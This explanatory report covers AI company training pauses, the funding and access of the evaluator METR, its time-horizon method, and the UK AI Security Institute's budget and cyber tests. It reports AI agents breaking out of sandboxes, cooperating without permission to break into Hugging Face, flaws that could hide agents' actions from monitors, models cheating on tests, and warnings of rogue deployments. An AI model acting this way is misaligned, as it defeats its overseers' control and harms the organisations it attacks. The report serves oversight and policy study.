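The three training pauses of August and September all responded to something that had already gone wrong. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) links OpenAI's first pause to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's decision to move engineers is a partial exception. Fortune (2026) reported that the moves began in April, three months before the company disclosed its own intrusions, though it may have had private reasons for concern by then.

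During its September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and restarted training on 1 October. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

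OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company's own staff can stop a release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and reports that the company had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. An outside critic could not have seen this behaviour, let alone acted on it before the model reached the public. But the researchers warned OpenAI during a run of embarrassing disclosures, when it had unusually strong reasons to listen, and it is impossible to know whether it would have listened a year earlier.

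Anthropic's postponement of pretraining from November to January is the only training pause that a company has described as preventive. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a model. Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step to improve security and alignment. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

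This only partly counts as a decision taken before any incident. The model in question did not exist yet, but Anthropic's earlier models had broken into three organisations, and protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the six weeks the company would have needed anyway.

The delay came nine months after Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, so a company can slow down without such a promise. But outsiders can no longer predict when it will. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September that the first pauses were a good start, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

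Amodei now wants a law that would let regulators block the training or release of a model whose risks are unacceptable. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. The company has also promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. Amodei's call for a law is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0, since a law would bind its competitors too, but until one is passed Anthropic can change its mind.

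### What gives a safety team standing

A team's influence depends first on whom its leader answers to. A co-founder and board member led Superalignment, and the team lost its only effective advocate when he fell out with the chief executive. Anthropic has a more formal position, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to develop or release models and checks that the policy has enough resources. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and complaints about the officer must reach a board member. But the officer shares the final decision on risk with the chief executive, and the February text has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies already pose.

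Control of compute matters almost as much. A safety team that must request chips every quarter competes with teams that bring in revenue, and the executives who decide are responsible for that revenue. OpenAI could have protected its pledge by stating an amount of compute for each year and having the board, rather than research managers, release it. Anyone could then have checked within months whether the team had received its share.

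Few safety teams clearly have a veto, which is stronger than a right to give advice. OpenAI's researchers warned about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company's leaders agreed with them. If the leaders had disagreed, the researchers could have resigned or gone to the press, but the company could still have sold the model. Critics of a full veto say that a safety team with nothing to lose from delay would use it too often. A company could meet that objection by letting its board overrule a veto but requiring the board to explain why in writing.

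AI companies pay staff partly in equity, so a safety researcher who delays a product may reduce her own wealth. If she holds $5 million of shares and a delay lowers the price by 4%, she loses $200,000. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when trading opened after it announced the November delay, which would have gained her $350,000. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently if a company withdrew a product that was already earning money. Because of the lockup, most of Anthropic's employees will still hold their shares in January, when the company decides whether to extend the delay.

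Equity can also keep people quiet after they leave. When the Superalignment team broke up, OpenAI was making departing employees sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign, broke the agreement or admitted that it existed could lose shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the paperwork.

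The terms affected what the public knew. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their shares or both, and his account of the missing compute appeared only after the team had gone. Anthropic now promises in its policy that no agreement will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that a non-disparagement clause exists. Jacob Coxon, a former employee, resigned over safety and spoke at the protest outside the company's headquarters in November. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date with each new model, and most staff who could describe the current one still depend on the company for their pay.

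## An independent evaluator: METR

METR (pronounced "meter") is a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, mainly to find out whether their developers could lose control of them. The name is short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR takes no payment from the companies whose models it assesses, but it can examine their unreleased models and internal records only with their permission.

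METR started as ARC Evals, a team within a research non-profit called the Alignment Research Center. The team published its first assessments, of GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023 and became a separate organisation that December. By November 2026 METR listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy staff.

METR's first large grant came in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organiser. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) names the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott among the initiative's donors. METR's *Updates*, a list of announcements, reports further commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is more than Longview, the second-largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, gave to the whole field in 2025.

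### What METR accepts and refuses

| Source | METR's position |
|---|---|
| Fees from AI companies for assessments | Refuses |
| Other funding from AI companies | Has never accepted any |
| Donations from employees of frontier AI companies | Refuses |
| Free access to models, and free computing credits to run them | Accepts |
| Foundations, individuals and pooled funds | Accepts |
| Governments | Accepts support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the EU's AI Office |

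In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, writes that METR needs a lot of money to hire researchers who could otherwise work at AI companies. It needs them to judge the companies' increasingly complicated arguments that their models are safe, and it has to raise more money as the companies raise their pay. METR can also offer recruits a look inside several companies, which no AI company can.

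In 2025 Barnes was open to gifts from AI company staff if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" seem to cover donor-advised funds, since an employee recommends the grants. METR therefore cannot accept any of the roughly $21 billion in shares that Anthropic's employees have pledged, at least while the donors work there. The rule does not mention former employees, who may hold just as many shares.

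Some evaluators disagree with METR about fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair payment, as in larger and better-established industries. METR can do without fees because philanthropists fund it, but they may not be able to fund every evaluator the industry might need.

METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits in six days at OpenAI in summer 2026. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably afford to buy credits for its most important work, but it could not buy access to a model that a company had decided not to show it.

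### Indirect links to the companies

Several of METR's supporters have money in the companies it assesses, so some of them could lose money if it published a damaging report. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy Schmidt Sciences also supports METR, invested in the same round. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic.

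METR does not name Coefficient Giving in its list of supporters, though the list ends with "many others". Coefficient's main donors say they have moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit.

METR also has personal and intellectual links to OpenAI and Anthropic. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she started METR, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, also worked there. METR helped develop the idea behind if-then commitments, and it published a description of "responsible scaling policies" in September 2023, the same month Anthropic adopted its own. METR now reviews Anthropic's risk reports, so it is judging a system it helped design.

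METR replies that its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure is a sensible answer to links like these, because a small field cannot staff an evaluator entirely with people who have never worked with the companies. Disclosure is harder to apply to donors. METR names many of them but does not state on its main page how much each gave, so an outsider cannot tell whether Tallinn's money pays for 1% of its work or 30%.

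### How METR measures a time horizon

METR is best known for the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four steps of the method.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions as the AI agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates.
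2. An AI agent tries each task six times. Staff look for runs in which the agent got a high score by cheating, and correct the scores.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

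A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so an agent with a four-hour horizon cannot necessarily do any four-hour job. The people METR times are also new to each task, so they are more like a freelancer on the first day than an experienced employee.

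Results also vary a lot around the average. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling every seven months, or every four

| Model | Release or test date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
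| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values date from January 2026. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so its current figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be smaller.

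METR first found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. After changing its set of tasks in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which makes the trend line steeper. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months.

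Forecasts depend heavily on which of these figures one uses. The table shows how long horizons would take to grow from 16 hours to 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 23 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 13 months |
| 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

Part of the disagreement is about which years to include. The longer series is less sensitive to a few unusual models, but it bases the forecast partly on old models that may be irrelevant. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, accepts that progress has sped up but predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) will by then take up a sizeable part of companies' computing budgets, so they will no longer be able to increase the computing they devote to it so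 quickly.

### When the tasks ran out

METR's measure could not settle that disagreement. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks at which the model often fails. If the model completes nearly all of them, that length lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends mainly on the shape of curve METR assumes. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that results were becoming more sensitive to such choices. In June, METR described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust, and its list of announcements up to 5 November includes no time horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

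Another group had a similar problem in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which tested how well the model does without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 sets of tasks, and the group had to add imaginary harder ones to get even a rough estimate.

METR's chart lost precision at a bad time. It had become a standard basis for forecasts of AI's effects, and two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An estimate of "at least 16 hours" is still useful as a minimum, but it cannot show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

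Longer tasks would restore the measure for a while. Suppose METR wanted 50 tasks of 160 hours each, with three people timed on every one at $100 an hour:

50 × 3 × 160 × $100 = $2.4 million

METR can afford that. Time is a bigger problem, because each attempt would take a month and some people would fail. If horizons double every four months, tasks four times as long as a model can now manage will be within models' reach in eight months. METR would have to start building and timing such tasks before the models they are meant to test exist.

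METR's *Featured Research* also describes a survey of 349 technical workers, whose typical answer was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR is sceptical that the effect is that large, with good reason, because its earlier experiment found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI helps them. AI companies hold the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, and they decide who sees it.

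### Access by permission

In its early years, METR had no firm right to test AI models. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR describing its pre-release evaluations as "informal" and saying that it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

Almost every assessment METR lists is a partnership with the developer. The three exceptions cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. A company with a closed model can decline to take part, and METR cannot compel it.

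The timing of METR's evaluations also depends on the companies. A time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so a few days with a model before its release are not enough. METR published its assessment of GPT-4o in August 2024, nearly three months after OpenAI released the model. By September 2026 it was quicker, publishing its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 on launch day.

But a test just before release misses whatever a company does with the model earlier. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them. In early 2026 it persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to let it study their most capable internal models, along with some private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue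 deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge.

METR published that warning on 19 May, seven weeks before the Hugging Face incident began. This is unusually good evidence that an institution saw a risk before it caused harm. But METR could only publish its warning, and the companies decided how to respond.

The companies have some good reasons to be careful about access. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds secrets from four rival companies is an obvious target, and one serious leak could end its access to all of them.

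### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated without permission during a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then invited outsiders to investigate the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators could see and what they found. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research.

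OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. It then invited the investigators back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. They took no fee and published on 26 August.

OpenAI set the range of dates the investigators could study and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but could not determine whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

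On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR published a list of what such an inquiry needs. The table compares what OpenAI provided with that list, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports it.

| What METR said investigators need | What they got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
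| Complete records of the agents' actions | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, since training was outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI said its own researchers had also lost access to the research model. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but OpenAI gave them more data when they asked. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they complained of gaps in their draft, OpenAI gave them a further, overlapping set of 1,196. A published report based only on the first two visits would have been much weaker.

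Even so, more than a thousand very long transcripts were too many for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The investigators saw no sign that the agents had lied, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they describe.

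The evaluators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they admit that this affected their judgement calls while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but this is the kind of pressure that leads to capture.

A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested a law to require it after serious incidents. This is a fair criticism of the system, but a less persuasive reason for METR to have refused, because the public would then have had only OpenAI's version.

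### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator has staff inside an AI company with continuing access to its models and records, so it does not need a new invitation for each inquiry. Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House agreement that included outside evaluation.

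The negotiations were about publication as much as access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible. On 14 October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

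The next day Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Its plan has three levels.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level |

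Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

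The first big test came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the question that the time horizon could no longer help answer. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other AI developers.

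Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how to automate AI research could help a careless rival do it, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its lead. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know what kinds are missing, which they would not under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence, and METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations.

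Other critics doubt that the team is big enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier company and will spend most of their time trying to keep up. Anthropic compares its scheme to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, whose staff rotate. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each evaluator. The team can still do useful work if it chooses its own questions and investigates a few thoroughly.

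Experts also told Reuters they worried about independence, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR's team. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may come to see problems as the staff do, or want to join them permanently. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk, but each new one would need time to learn the company's systems.

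OpenAI has moved more slowly, as far as outsiders can tell. METR's announcements up to 5 November include the three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, but no embedded team there.

### Whether a cap on each funder would help

One proposed safeguard would limit the share of an evaluator's income that can come from any one funder. Barnes previously applied this kind of limit to a whole group of donors by requiring that less than half of METR's funding come from AI company employees.

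A cap can be expensive. Because each gift also increases the total, the largest gift an evaluator can accept is:

Largest gift = cap ÷ (1 − cap) × money from everyone else

Suppose that one foundation offers $30 million and all other donors together give $20 million.

| Cap on one funder | Most the foundation can give | Evaluator's total income |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $50 million |
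| 50% | $20 million | $40 million |
| 20% | $5 million | $25 million |

A 20% cap would cut this evaluator's budget in half. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026. To accept that much in one year under a 20% cap, Epoch would need about $104 million from other funders, so it would probably have to turn down most of the money.

A cap can also fail to limit dependence on donors. If one donor gives an evaluator 15% of its income directly and supplies 40% of a pooled fund that provides another 20%, that donor's true share is 23%. METR receives money through several such funds. Ten unrelated donors who all own Anthropic shares would also easily stay under a cap, despite having the same financial interest.

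A donor's influence depends on the terms of a grant as well as its size. A donor who has irrevocably promised 40% of the budget for five years may have less influence than one who provides 15% and decides every year whether to continue. A sensible rule capping each donor's share would exempt new evaluators for a few years, trace money through pooled funds and allow a larger share when the donor cannot take it back. It would also require evaluators to publish the amounts they receive, as Epoch does for gifts of $70,000 or more, because nobody can enforce the cap without knowing them.

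No cap would have given METR access to the model it could not query at OpenAI, or to the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Evaluators need firmer terms of access for that. A contract could set a minimum period and require the company to give public reasons if it ended the arrangement early, for example after a critical report.

Evaluators can also collect evidence without a company's permission. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international body to watch for AI systems escaping human control, using sources such as conversations users have posted online and public records of internet infrastructure. Companies could not cut off most of this evidence by ending an agreement, but it is usually less informative than their private records. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high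 confidence. After consulting 14 experts, they concluded that lasting funding from outside the industry would help such monitoring more than any other structural change.

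## A well-funded state institute: the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body within the British government. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, and funds research on making AI safer. It is the best-funded government body of its kind, so it does not need money from the philanthropists who support METR. But it has no legal right to access models, and in September 2026 it lost access to one of the most capable models.

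### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as a taskforce on frontier AI, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in the summer of 2023 with £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so he could get decisions much faster than FHI could at Oxford.

The taskforce grew quickly, as the timeline on AISI's website shows. In its first 11 weeks it recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio. By the end of October 2023 it had tripled the capacity of its research team and helped establish the UK's fastest supercomputer. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. By February 2024 the institute had started pre-deployment testing, less than eight months after the taskforce began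 work.

AISI had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute, put the number at over 100 in its annual report for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). Some senior recruits came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2024 AISI opened an office in San Francisco, partly to hire people who live near the AI companies.

AISI pays more than the normal civil service scales. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000, made up of a civil service salary and an allowance for scarce skills. AI companies still pay more. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) lists the recruitment of top technical people at these salaries as one of AISI's successes. Like METR, AISI lets researchers study unreleased models from several rival companies, and it can also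 take their findings to the prime minister. It is less clear how long these people stay, because headcount can grow even when turnover is high.

### The budget

The Spending Review of June 2025 gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. An opinion column in Mint puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years.

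In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million in his budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this money, though it specifies three years for a smaller sum going to a new institute on AI and the economy. What AISI can do depends heavily on the period.

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Annual budget | Increase |
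|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | £60 million | £126 million | 91% |
| Three years | £40 million | £106 million | 61% |
| Four years | £30 million | £96 million | 45% |

Short-term funding would work well for buying computing power. Hiring depends more on whether the funding continues, since a scientist who leaves a well-paid job will want to know whether her new one will exist in three years.

techUK, the technology industry's trade association, calls the increase in AISI's budget "a welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* and notes that it had asked for one. Companies do not usually lobby for their overseer to get more money. They may value AISI's tests, which give them expert help with finding flaws, and they may also prefer a body that cannot give them orders. Their support alone is not evidence that they have captured AISI.

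Taxpayers fund AISI, but other parts of the same package depend more on AI companies. The government is spending £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

### Testing, software and grants

Under voluntary agreements, the major developers give AISI access to models before release. Its staff test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and how well it can act without supervision. They also try to get past its safeguards. By March 2026 they had tested more than 30 models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. A developer can fix such flaws before releasing the model, but it isn't required to.

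Testers also have to watch for models that break the rules of a test, which AISI calls "cheating". Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarises AISI's research on this. As models become more capable, their cheating may become more damaging and harder to detect. An evaluator who misses it could report that a model is good at a task when the model has only found a way round the task.

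AISI gives away much of its test software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a program for building and running evaluations. Testers can use Inspect to give a model tools, hold a multi-turn conversation with the model, and have another model grade the answers. Safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's tools. Shared software makes it easier for one evaluator to repeat another's test, and it would remain available if AISI closed.

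The institute also makes grants. In October 2024 it invited researchers to apply for up to £200,000 each to study how society could withstand the effects of AI, and it announced 20 recipients in April 2025.

Its largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, pays for alignment research outside government. By February 2026 it had raised more than £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. If all the money went to those projects, the average grant would be about £450,000.

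OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million of the total, roughly a fifth. It said its money would not influence the selection, because the scheme's reviewers had already vetted the projects and the gift would pay for more of them. Vetting projects first leaves a donor little chance to steer the choice. It offers less protection over several rounds, since a company that dislikes the first results can decline to pay for the next set. But £5.6 million is less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget, so AISI could replace OpenAI's contribution if it had to, which few recipients of philanthropic grants could do.

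### Forecasting cyberattacks

AISI's work on hacking is a good test of its foresight. Like METR, AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, in this case cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and new models then exceeded both trends.

The growth in a year follows from the doubling time:

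Growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Ministers' letter, April 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |

Someone who planned defences using the first estimate would have prepared, after a year, for tasks half as long as the second estimate implied. AISI was right that the danger was growing exponentially, but it twice underestimated how fast. Its revisions were still useful because it published the second estimate months before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers on a scale that made the news.

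Ministers first used the findings prominently in April 2026, the week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. AISI had tested Mythos and found it substantially more capable of cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government passed on this finding and wrote that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months". That wording is broader than AISI's evidence, which concerned only cyber tasks.

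### What ministers did next

A week after the letter, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told a conference in Glasgow that the government was preparing a "national cyber shield", which would use AI to find and repair software flaws. The Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* adds that ministers promised £90 million to strengthen smaller businesses' defences. They also wrote to more than 180 large companies, asking them to sign a voluntary cybersecurity pledge.

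Larger measures took longer:

| Date in 2026 | What had happened | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| April | AISI's test of Mythos | Warned businesses, invited them to sign the pledge and announced the cyber shield |
| 12 October | AI agents had broken into companies and an Australian government website | Promised plans for handling such incidents and possible changes to a cybersecurity bill |
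| 28 October | AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language | Gave £60 million to the shield, £120 million to AISI and £40 million to a new unit for incidents involving AI agents |
| 30 November | AISI had warned the prime minister about loss of control, and an AI-assisted attack had disrupted the welfare ministry | Published AISI's letter and created a cabinet committee on AI |

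The government gave advice quickly but was slow to do almost everything else. The first money for the shield came six months after Jarvis announced it. In April ministers promised a National Cyber Action Plan for the summer, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that on 12 October it was still due "soon". The cybersecurity bill had been before Parliament since November 2025. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, as saying that the October announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

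In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced it to take some services offline. Ministers had seven months' warning of this kind of attack. Nobody has yet established who was responsible, so it is impossible to say whether faster action after April would have prevented it.

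The new National Agentic Security Unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to the trade magazine Professional Security. The government is setting it up months after such incidents began, so it responds to a known harm, though it may be ready for worse ones. The unit will need records that only the developers hold. When OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, it chose the dates they could study. A government unit with no power to demand records could be limited in the same way.

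The prime minister still listens to AISI. On 29 November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out its assessment of the risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They thought AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but said they were highly uncertain.

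Burnham cited the letter in Parliament the next day and had it published. He will chair the cabinet committee. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI will also publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham wants an agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Few research bodies have their advice taken up at that level within a day. None of these steps yet imposes a duty on AI companies.

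### A test that lasted one use

On 1 December AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from SpecterOps, an American security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design.

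Many such tests contain a deliberate weakness for the attacker to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy. The model began with a connection to the network and no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI gave it the objective and no other guidance.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
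| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. AISI staff had expected the test to last for months. AISI says in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that "it was solved the first time we used it".

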